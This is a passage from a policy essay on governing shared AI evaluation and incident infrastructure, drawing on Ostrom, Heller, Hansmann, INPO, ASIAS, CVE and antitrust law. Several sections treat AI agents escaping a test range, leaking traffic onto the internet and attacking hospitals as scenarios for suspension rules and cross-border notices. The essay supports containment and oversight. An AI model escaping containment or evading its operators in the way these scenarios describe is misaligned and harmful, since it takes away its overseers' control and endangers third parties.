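Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues (2021) adapt the list for shared data in *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom’s Principles to Data Commons Governance*. They want sanctions to reflect intent and harm, so a developer would face a lighter penalty for a technician's mistake with a network cable than for copying the secret tasks. They also treat a common purpose as part of the boundaries. This could cause trouble at the range, since a facility that exists to help its members fix their models needs different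 publication rules from one that exists to inform the public.

The principles describe what successful groups had in common, which doesn't prove that adopting them causes success. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 relevant studies and found the principles well supported, though all of the cases involved natural resources. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) describes experiments in which people who share a resource overuse it less when they can talk to each other, even though standard game theory predicts that talk without enforcement should make no difference. It also cites large studies of forests and of irrigation systems in Nepal that challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than users do, though governments might still do better in many cases.

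### From fishing villages to a few rich rivals

Garrido-Merchán applies Ostrom's eight principles to AI in a grid, with a column for each principle and five rows for things people might share (data, computing power, models, energy, and knowledge and evaluation). Ten types of institution occupy parts of the grid, from cooperatives that pool their members' data to public supercomputers. Benchmarks belong in the knowledge and evaluation row. Volunteers build and maintain many of them, but rich companies tend to benefit most and contribute least, and the volunteers can do little about it.

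The paper's main claim is that an institution lasts only if it covers several rows. For instance, if six developers jointly control the tests but run them on one member's cloud computers, that member can raise the price or cut the others off. The claim is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Garrido-Merchán read the published literature, scored how developed each cell of the grid is, and calls the result "a map, not a measurement". Many of the AI institutions are less than ten years old, so nobody knows yet whether they will last. None of the ten types is a secret test facility shared by direct competitors.

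Cooperation should be easier in some ways for AI developers, because six companies can meet in one room and each can afford experts to check on the others. But a developer may doubt that shared evaluation infrastructure will matter in three years, and so may have less reason to maintain it than a fishing family has to protect waters it expects its grandchildren to fish.

Suppose membership is worth b a year to a developer, and the range has a probability d of surviving each year. If cheating means expulsion, the future benefits that a cheat gives up are worth

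b × d / (1 − d)

Let b be $2 million, and suppose that secretly copying the test tasks is worth $10 million. If d is 90%, the future benefits are worth $18 million, so the developer gains more by staying honest. If d is 70%, they are worth only $4.7 million, so it gains more by cheating. This calculation also assumes that the other members would certainly catch the cheating. Fines may not help much unless they are large enough to matter to companies that spend billions on computing power.

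Ostrom's list also gives little guidance on bystanders. Her third principle gives most people affected by the rules a say in changing them, but in her cases these were mainly the people who used the resource. Giving hospitals a vote on a test range they don't use goes further than letting a village's fishers vote on nets.

### Suspending the tests

Now suppose that staff at the range see signs that an agent's traffic is leaking onto the internet. The board has to decide whether to suspend all tests. If the leak is real, each of the eight members independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a suspension. The chance that all eight agree is

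0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

A simple majority needs only five votes and succeeds 99.5% of the time. An even lower threshold would risk more needless suspensions, because members sometimes panic. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of wanting a suspension when there is no leak.

| Votes needed | Chance of suspending when the leak is real | Chance of suspending when there is no leak |
|---|---|---|
| One | Almost 100% | 34% |
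| Five | 99.5% | Almost none |
| Six | 96% | Almost none |
| Eight | 43% | Almost none |

In practice, members' votes depend on their circumstances. If two developers are about to release models, each may have only a 50% chance of agreeing. A proposal that needs unanimity then passes 13% of the time, while one that needs a majority still passes 96% of the time. If all six developers are racing to release, however, a proposal may not get even a majority.

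Voting also takes time. Suppose all eight members will vote yes, and their replies arrive independently after exponentially distributed waiting times that average 12 hours. A rule requiring five votes would then take about 11 hours on average to satisfy, and a rule requiring all eight about 33. An agent can do a lot of damage in 11 hours. At Britain's AI Security Institute, staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alarm without waiting for a vote.

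The board could therefore let the operator suspend tests immediately, with any suspension ending after 72 hours unless a majority of the board extends it. If the operator fails to act, a majority can order a suspension itself. This combines the operator's speed with the board's better judgment.

The operator should act well before it is sure. If a three-day pause costs $2 million and an unstopped leak would cost $20 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a leak is above 10%. At that threshold, as many as nine pauses in ten could prove unnecessary. If the board punished the operator for each of them, the operator would soon start waiting too long. The board should review the alarms the operator ignored as well as the ones it acted on, and publish the reasons for both.

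Emergency powers can also spread to decisions that aren't emergencies. The OECD essay warns that some decisions only seem urgent to the technical staff. For example, staff have to stop a leak immediately, but a change to the passing score can wait for a meeting.

### Too many vetoes

Unanimity fails more than half the time in this example even though every member is inclined to agree. Heller (1998), a legal scholar, described the general problem after asking why many Moscow shops stood empty in the 1990s while street kiosks outside them were full of goods. Opening a shop required the consent of too many people with rights over it. Heller's "anticommons" is the opposite of Hardin's pasture because many people can each keep the others out, so the resource goes to waste.

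Moscow may not have been the best example. Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, argues that kiosks were common because credit was scarce and they needed less money to set up. Taxes, corruption and organised crime also discouraged larger businesses. The problem with vetoes doesn't depend on Moscow, though, and would apply to a pooled archive of test logs. If an investigator needed permission from all eight members for each search, and each independently agreed 90% of the time, most searches would be blocked.

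Developers will still want some vetoes, especially over their own secrets. The board can keep these narrow. A developer might be able to block the release of its source code, but not a search of the logs by an investigator who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and certainly not a decision to suspend tests.

### When users should own their supplier

Even with good voting rules, a group can spend more on running a facility than it saves by owning it. Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, examined this trade-off in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) to explain why investors own most large companies, while farmers often own dairies and some wholesalers belong to the hardware shops they supply.

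Any group that deals with a firm could own it, including its customers, workers, suppliers and investors. Owners bear the costs of supervising managers, taking risks and making decisions together. Everyone else bears the costs of dealing with the firm by contract, which are high if it has little competition, if customers can't easily leave or if they can't judge its work. In a simplified form of Hansmann's theory, the best owner is the group j with the lowest total

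Oⱼ + sum of Cᵢ for every other group i

where O is a group's cost of owning the firm and C its cost of dealing with the firm by contract.

Suppose investors could own the test range at a cost of $2 million a year, but their overcharging would cost the developers $9 million, for a total of $11 million. If the developers owned it, supervision and meetings would cost them $5 million and raising money from outside investors another $1 million, for a total of $6 million, so the developers should own it. But if they quarrelled so much that supervision and meetings cost $12 million, the total would be $13 million, and they would be better off paying the investors' prices.

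Hansmann thought that quarrels of this kind explain much of who owns what. Ownership by workers or customers is most common where the owners have similar interests, as with farmers who sell the same crop or law partners who do similar work. Owners with different interests take longer to decide, and one faction may exploit the rest. They may also go round in circles. Suppose three developers have to choose how to spend a surplus:

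- A prefers hacking tests, then biology tests, then lower fees.
- B prefers biology tests, then lower fees, then hacking tests.
- C prefers lower fees, then hacking tests, then biology tests.

Two of the three prefer hacking tests to biology tests, two prefer biology tests to lower fees, and two prefer lower fees to hacking tests. Whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else, so the result depends on who sets the order of the votes.

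By Hansmann's reasoning, the six developers could sensibly own the range's machines together, because they all want the machines to be cheap, secure and available. They are much less likely to agree on which dangers to test for and what to publish, so they could leave those decisions to someone else.

His theory compares costs only for people who deal with the firm. If an agent escapes from the range and attacks a hospital, the patients have no contract with the range, so the comparison leaves out their losses. Hansmann's account of nonprofits is more useful for the public verdicts on models. He argued that when the people who rely on a service can't judge its quality and are too scattered to run it, a firm with no owners can be best, because nobody can pocket the money saved by doing worse work.

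### The nuclear industry's institute

The American nuclear industry is the best-known example of rivals policing one another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors feared that another accident at any plant could put them all out of business. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year.

Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since. INPO had 27 members in 2007. Its budget that year was $81.6 million, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), and came mostly from dues, which depend on how many plants and reactors each member has. It now has 22 members, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's regulator. INPO wrote part of that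 report. INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and those of member companies, and a council of 10 to 15 outsiders advises it, so by the definition used here INPO is closer to a club.

INPO's teams, which include employees of other members, visit each plant about every two years and score it from 1 to 5. The companies' chief executives must attend a meeting about the results. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, as saying that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear station but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

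If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive speaks to the member's chief executive, then to its board. The last resort is suspension, which would make it hard for a plant to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. Insurers also see INPO's evaluations, and a bad one can raise a member's premiums long before INPO considers suspension.

The industry's record improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, most plants had no such shutdowns, and radiation doses and workplace accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. INPO was not the only cause, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Every American plant belonged to INPO, so there were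 no non-members to compare them with. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) mentions a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the corrosion in time.

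Safety in a nuclear plant often pays for itself. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a member that follows good advice can save money within a year. AI developers have less to gain from a stricter test that delays their release and mainly protects other people.

They also face less outside pressure. A presidential commission on Three Mile Island helped persuade the industry to create INPO, and the NRC can order a plant to close. INPO must make sure the NRC learns of any violation it finds, even if the company doesn't report it. GAO (1991), the congressional audit office, reviewed the NRC's relationship with INPO at the request of two members of Congress. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, now calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and has cited the industry's safety culture to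 defend plans for fewer government inspections. Fewer inspections would weaken one of the pressures that helped make INPO work.

### Pooling flight data

The American aviation industry shares data through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which is separate from NASA's reporting system for individuals. The industry and its regulator, the FAA, started ASIAS in 2007 with seven airlines. More than 220 operators have now joined, including 45 commercial air carriers, according to ASIAS.

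Airlines contribute flight recordings and pilots' reports to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs the database. Each contributor owns its data, and no other participant can look at it directly. Analysts remove identifying details and combine the data, so an airline can compare itself with the rest of the industry without seeing any particular competitor's results. A joint government and industry safety team oversees the use of the data and helps decide what to study. Flight Safety Foundation described an executive board with an industry co-chair, Paul Morell of US Airways.

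ASIAS has no scale of penalties like INPO's. Participation is voluntary, nobody may use the data to punish anyone, and safety teams ask companies to adopt improvements instead of ordering them to. The pressure to improve comes from the government. Two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, and the following year a White House commission told the FAA to cut the rate of fatal accidents by four-fifths within a decade. The FAA can also make its own rules if voluntary measures fail.

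ASIAS reports that its studies have led to 24 sets of safety improvements. Some of these, which the industry adopted in 2014, were the first that were not prompted by an accident or incident. Another analysis helped change the approach to a runway in Denver to keep aircraft further apart. These benefits are believable, though nobody can count how many crashes they prevented, if any. The industry's most impressive figure, an 83% fall in the rate of fatal accidents, isn't evidence for ASIAS, because a safety team announced it in the year the programme started.

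On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) sets out the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board. Over the previous three years or so, planes and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. ASIAS had access to this data but did not actively monitor it. The Army did not take part in ASIAS. The airline did, but had no access to the radar data that showed how close the aircraft were coming. Helicopter operators often didn't know that they had set off collision warnings in other aircraft, and when one found out, it changed its procedures.

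The collision is also poor evidence for state control. The FAA had more of the data than anyone and missed the danger too. A group of air traffic controllers at the airport had seen the danger and, after a near miss in the same area in 2013, proposed moving or closing that part of the helicopter route. Managers higher up in the FAA did not act. The FAA removed the section from its charts six weeks after the crash. Ostrom's third principle would have given the people who worked with the route every day some power to change it.

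The Washington collision suggests that pooling logs is not enough for AI developers. Someone also needs a duty to search the logs, clear criteria for what counts as a near miss, and a way to warn everyone involved, including those who never joined the pool.

### Capture by the largest members

A developer that pays most of the bill will expect most of the control. If the three developers in the earlier cost-sharing example had votes in proportion to their payments, the largest would have 74% and could outvote the other two together. Garrido-Merchán warns of the same danger in online organisations where people can buy voting tokens.

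Giving each member one vote prevents this, but a member can still threaten to leave. The members can make leaving harder by requiring two years' notice and payment of a fair share of any debts. They can also keep a reserve so that the range can operate for a while if its largest customer leaves. None of these measures would force a developer to submit its most dangerous model for testing.

The six developers could also act together against everyone else. A proposal needs five votes, so five developers who agree can pass it without either of the two outside members. If the developers split four to two, one outside vote is enough to carry it. Requiring seven votes to drop a test or weaken containment would help, because the six developers would then always need at least one outsider. Any two members could then keep an outdated test in use, which wastes some money but is usually less dangerous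 than losing a good one.

The outside members also need staff, pay and full access to the range's records, or they will depend on the developers to explain what they are voting on. Their appointment should not depend on the developers.

### Secrecy

INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential because it thinks employees would otherwise stop speaking frankly. Members may not use the information to gain a competitive advantage, and they avoid bringing INPO's documents into lawsuits. ASIAS protects its data for a similar reason. The Washington Times (2013) reported that confidentiality agreements limited how the FAA could use the data, but an FAA official replied that airlines would not share the data without them.

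Engineers probably say more in private, but people living near a reactor can't tell from a secret score whether it is safe. INPO partly addresses this through its duty to make sure the regulator hears about violations, and the test range could have the same duty. Like an incident-sharing channel, the range could also publish statistics, such as how often it suspended tests and whether each member fixed the problems it found. The two outside members could check these statistics.

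### Newcomers

A group of established companies can use safety rules to keep competitors out. It might charge a large entrance fee, demand years of records that a new company can't have, or delay testing the new company's model until a rival has released a similar one. The usual remedies are published entry conditions, fees based on use, and a right to appeal to someone outside the group. ASIAS, the US program for sharing aviation safety data, is some evidence that a group can stay open. It started with large airlines and now includes many small operators and helicopter companies.

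The nuclear industry has lately had the opposite problem, because newcomers are reluctant to join. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to a system designed around larger reactors. Oklo hoped to join. TerraPower had already joined INPO and was the first advanced reactor company to do so, according to the American Nuclear Society (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). INPO has invited newcomers onto a committee that helps adapt its methods to their designs.

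AI developers could face the same choice. A new company might reasonably object to paying for a range that six large companies designed for their own models, and lighter rules for small developers would address that objection. But a small company can have a dangerous model, so the rules should be lighter on fees and paperwork but not on containment.

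## What governments permit, fund, require or run themselves

The six developers on the hypothetical test range are competitors, and agreements between competitors attract scrutiny under competition law. The developers can govern a shared resource together only if governments allow it. A government can also pay for the resource, require developers to use it, or run it without giving them a vote.

### Competition law

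Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that uncertainty about this law can deter developers even from cooperation that courts would allow.

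The risk depends on what they do together, roughly as follows.

| What rivals do | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about jailbreaks and near misses | Rule of reason | Warnings that reveal prices, customers or release plans |
| Share a test range | Rule of reason | Shutting out a competitor, or banning members from testing elsewhere |
| Pause when an auditor they all hire says so | Unclear | One developer's failed test stops another's release |
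| Sign an agreement to pause | Possibly illegal per se | Penalties for members that keep working |
| Pause separately, each by its own choice | Little concern | Private promises that the others will follow |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research, offers some protection. Courts must judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of triple that amount. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month for chatbots, and a court finds that an agreement cost them 5% of the value for six months. They lost $60 million, so the developers would normally owe $180 million. Even a one in a thousand chance of that judgment is an expected cost of $180,000, more than four times what the lesson in the first section's example was worth to each developer.

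The act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, and developers have to notify the government of a formal project. Notification is manageable for a test range with a written contract, but not for two researchers who want to discuss a jailbreak the same day.

Developers can reduce the risk by limiting the information they share. For example, a test range's booking calendar reveals when each member plans to release a model, so the operator should keep it private. The operator can also remove customers' names and prices from reports. Each developer can decide for itself how to respond to a warning. Publishing the entry conditions makes it harder for a newcomer to claim that competitors shut it out.

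If the members have also promised never to release an untested model, suspending tests after a leak at the range would halt every member's releases, and a plaintiff could call that a restriction on output. Letting members use another approved facility would weaken the complaint.

### Pauses and the September lawsuit

Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) examines a detailed scheme for joint pauses proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop developing similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. But the promises, inspections and penalties that would make such a pause hold also help a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement.

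Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead concedes that courts might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any transaction. The engineers' case is also less of a problem for a shared test range, whose members can still compete on price and quality.

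On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down together. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for a waiver before starting work.

Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies made an illegal deal, largely through their leaders' public statements on 12 September, and that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal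 agreement*).

The suit may well fail, because executives can publicly welcome a proposal without agreeing to carry it out. It also concerns the pace of development, not shared tests or warnings. But it shows a weakness in any waiver that is only a federal agency's promise not to sue, because these subscribers could have sued anyway.

### Exemption or guidance

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, calling them outdated. The guidelines had included a "safety zone" for groups with a combined market share of no more than 20%, which would have been of little use to the largest AI developers. In comments on a replacement, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for explicit protection for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies were still revising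 the guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend it more easily than Congress can amend a statute. The experts were asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, however, and might have been less wary of a channel for reporting near misses.

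Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), by contrast, argues that guidance from federal agencies leaves companies uncertain, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, and an official opinion on a particular plan often takes months. The same problem arose in cybersecurity. In April 2014 the agencies said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, but companies remained uncertain until Congress passed an exemption in December 2015.

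It is hard to tell how much competition law deters AI developers from working together on safety. The Frontier Model Forum's director told Congress that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Yet the same members have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025 without any exemption. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an analysis by the lawyer Miller, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A company that would rather not tell its competitors about a failure can also use competition law as an excuse.

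Several critics doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration used that term to mean an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and an exemption at the same time. However, Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so distrusting the companies doesn't necessarily mean opposing guidance.

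### A proposed exemption

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate. (The Just Security article supporting the bill was written by people whose organisation advised the sponsors.) The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation.

The first is exchanging information or assistance about listed risks, such as AI that helps people build weapons or that escapes its operators' control. Assistance includes hardware, data and staff, so a shared test range would probably qualify. The cooperation must be exclusively for safety, and no more than an insubstantial part of it may serve any other purpose. If the members also used the range to produce scores for advertising, they might lose the exemption.

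The second is agreeing to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. Developers would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, but would not have to wait for approval. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, which makes sense if it describes an unfixed flaw but makes less sense once the danger has passed.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove its good faith and its purpose, so it could still face an expensive lawsuit, though with a better chance of winning. Even if the company proved both, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop the cooperation by showing that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall. The bill says that its protection for exchanging information doesn't allow price-fixing or boycotts. It doesn't repeat that warning for joint delays, so the limits on those would depend largely on how strictly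 courts read "exclusive purpose".

Senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Even a successful exemption may not last. The 2015 cybersecurity law now depends on a stopgap that expires on 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law's protections through 2035. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a long renewal has stalled because Senator Rand Paul insists on adding a provision about speech. Companies that set up a shared channel under such a law need a plan for the channel in case the protections lapse.

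### The common list of software flaws

Funding can lapse as suddenly as legal protection. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a numbered list of publicly known software flaws, which lets a manufacturer and a hospital technician know they are discussing the same one. The nonprofit MITRE has run it since 1999, largely with American government money, and hundreds of organisations around the world assign the numbers.

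On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the board of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which maintains a public list of software vulnerabilities, that MITRE's contract to run it would expire the next day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract at the last moment for 11 months, until March 2026. In a plan published in September 2025, CISA argued against privatising the list and promised to consider more diverse funding sources.

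Others had already started to prepare alternatives. Some of the programme's board members announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, hoping to end the programme's dependence on a single government. In May 2025, the EU's cybersecurity agency opened a European database, which EU law had required before the scare. A computer security centre in Luxembourg launched GCVE, a system that lets separate organisations number flaws without a central authority.

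A list of names is hard to split up, because its value comes from everyone using the same names. If four separate lists numbered the same flaws, users would need six tables to translate directly between every pair. Both new European systems avoid much of this problem by also including the existing CVE numbers. Several organisations can therefore run their own databases without losing the shared names, provided they keep the references up to date.

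More funders don't automatically make a programme safer. Suppose each funder has an independent 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. A programme with one funder has a 10% chance of losing its money. With five funders that each pay exactly a fifth of the cost, the chance that at least one withdraws is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Each loss is smaller, but the programme is now more likely to have a budget gap. The chance of a gap falls to about 0.9% if any three of the five can cover the whole cost, because they pay more than they need to or have built up a reserve. An AI incident channel with several sponsors would need a similar surplus or reserve.

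### What the Accord asks for

Governments can avoid both free-riding and the competition problem by requiring developers to act. Felstead points out that companies obeying a law that orders them to pause are not conspiring. A law could also make every developer contribute to a common test range.

The US federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

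These deadlines don't create a shared auditor, test range or reporting channel. Six companies can comply by hiring six auditors, who may use different methods and keep their results separate. The minimum standards could become a common rule, but they come a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might check compliance, so a company could choose its auditor before anyone knows how demanding the job will be. The audits would be much more useful to everyone else if the standards specified a common format for findings and required auditors to report failures that could affect other developers.

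Congress has considered firmer rules. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a proposal under which developers would report accidents to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, and licensed private organisations would audit the developers. Each violation would carry a $1 million fine. In the earlier auction example, a week's delay cost a developer $3 million, so the fine might not persuade it to hold back a release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing models before release and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

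The 2025 US AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the White House's cyber office, and it would pass information about AI security threats between critical infrastructure sectors. Hospitals and power companies could learn from one another about attacks on their AI systems, which they can't do through the Frontier Model Forum's channel. But the center would depend on what developers chose to disclose, because the plan gave it no power to demand reports. To be useful, it would also need a way to get answers from developers about suspicious agents within hours.

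### The case for public testing

A government that runs its own test facility doesn't need rival developers to agree with one another. Each developer deals with the government separately, which also makes it harder to sustain a claim that they conspired. The facility's income needn't depend on pleasing its clients, and people an unsafe model might harm have at least an indirect say through elections.

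Governments also hold information that no private tester can safely collect, most clearly about nuclear weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic described working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear arsenal, on a program that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. The agency's experts supplied indicators of risk, and Anthropic built the detector and tested it on artificial conversations, where it was 96% accurate. The two sides could do this without sharing weapon designs or users' conversations.

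Secrecy is also the first objection, because an agency can hide a bad result or its own mistake behind the rules that protect weapon designs. The June 2026 executive order on AI called for a voluntary framework that lets the government examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose how the framework works. Outsiders can't judge a test without knowing its methods or results. The British AI Security Institute's public account of its own incident suggests that a government tester can be more open, but openness shouldn't depend on the good intentions of an institution's current managers. A law could require the agency to publish a summary within, say, 30 days and to show an independent inspector whatever it withholds.

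**Political control** is harder to fix. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 18 days. According to an article carried by the Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group, the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on safety protocols and report malicious activity. In a letter, the commerce secretary reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change". The department may have had good security reasons for all of this, but a government with that much discretion could use a safety test to punish a company for its politics, or go easy on one that sells it weapons software.

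In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns against leaving advanced AI to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", and proposes dividing power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside organisations. For a test facility, one body could run the tests while another decided whether to restrict a model. A fixed term for the director and several years of guaranteed funding would also make it harder for a minister to punish an unwelcome result.

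Capacity may be the most immediate problem. The AI Security Institute has to cover many developers, but its planned £60 million a year is less than half of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in evaluation.

A busy public facility would also make developers wait. In a standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and variable test lengths, the average time from request to result is

T / (1 − ρ)

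where T is the average length of a test and ρ is the fraction of the time that the facility is busy. If a test takes a week and the facility is busy half the time, a developer gets its result after two weeks on average. At 90% it takes ten weeks. To finish within 30 days on average, the facility would have to stand idle for nearly a quarter of the year. Finance ministries tend to see idle staff as waste, and the model is optimistic because developers often want tests at the same time.

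Contractors can do some of the work at publicly owned facilities. They operate most of the US Energy Department's national laboratories, for example, and can offer pay and hiring terms that a ministry can't. The government could own a test range and its secret questions, hire one operator for the range and keep a second, private facility on contract for busy periods. This would bring back some of the market's problems, but the operators would answer to the government instead of to the developers whose models they test.

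### What states can share

A government facility covers the developers that cooperate with that government. An AI agent that escapes in one country can attack computers in another within seconds, so states have some reason to share infrastructure even when they distrust each other.

If three developers in another country joined the five pooling incident reports in the earlier example, the chance of a second case appearing in the pool within a year would rise from 59% to 83%. This assumes the newcomers report honestly, but a government might stop them from reporting anything embarrassing.

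*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers three dangers of joint research: improving dangerous capabilities, exposing sensitive information, and giving one side a chance to harm the other. It concludes that shared protocols and methods for verifying agreements may be suitable areas for cooperation. For AI evaluation, incident-sharing and monitoring infrastructure, the same dangers suggest sharing some things much more readily than others.

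| What rival states might share | Benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for isolating tests | Fewer escapes in either country | Small, if the rules omit details of particular systems |
| Notice of an escaped agent | Victims can trace and stop it sooner | Reveals what a developer was testing |
| Methods for verifying a pause | Each side can check the other's promises | Inspectors may learn commercial or military secrets |
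| Records of suspicious users | Catches people who spread their work across countries | Helps governments watch dissidents |
| Jailbreaks and secret weapons questions | Developers can test more models | Gives the other side a tool for attack |

As a first step, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). When the two countries' presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

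An emergency channel is useful only if somebody has a reason to use it. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, Soviet authorities said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That September, states adopted a convention that requires governments to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that might affect them. Governments still have to trust one another to obey it, but radiation is hard to conceal once it crosses a border. An AI agent can hide where it came from, so a government that stays silent may expect to escape blame.

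The American and Chinese governments could agree beforehand on what triggers a notice, such as an agent reaching foreign computers without authorisation, and on who will answer notices at night. They could also promise not to treat a prompt notice as an admission of legal responsibility. But a notice is of limited use unless each government can quickly reach the developer or cloud company that can shut the agent down.

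Sharing containment rules requires less trust, because any government can publish good ones and a developer in a rival country can copy them without sharing information in return.
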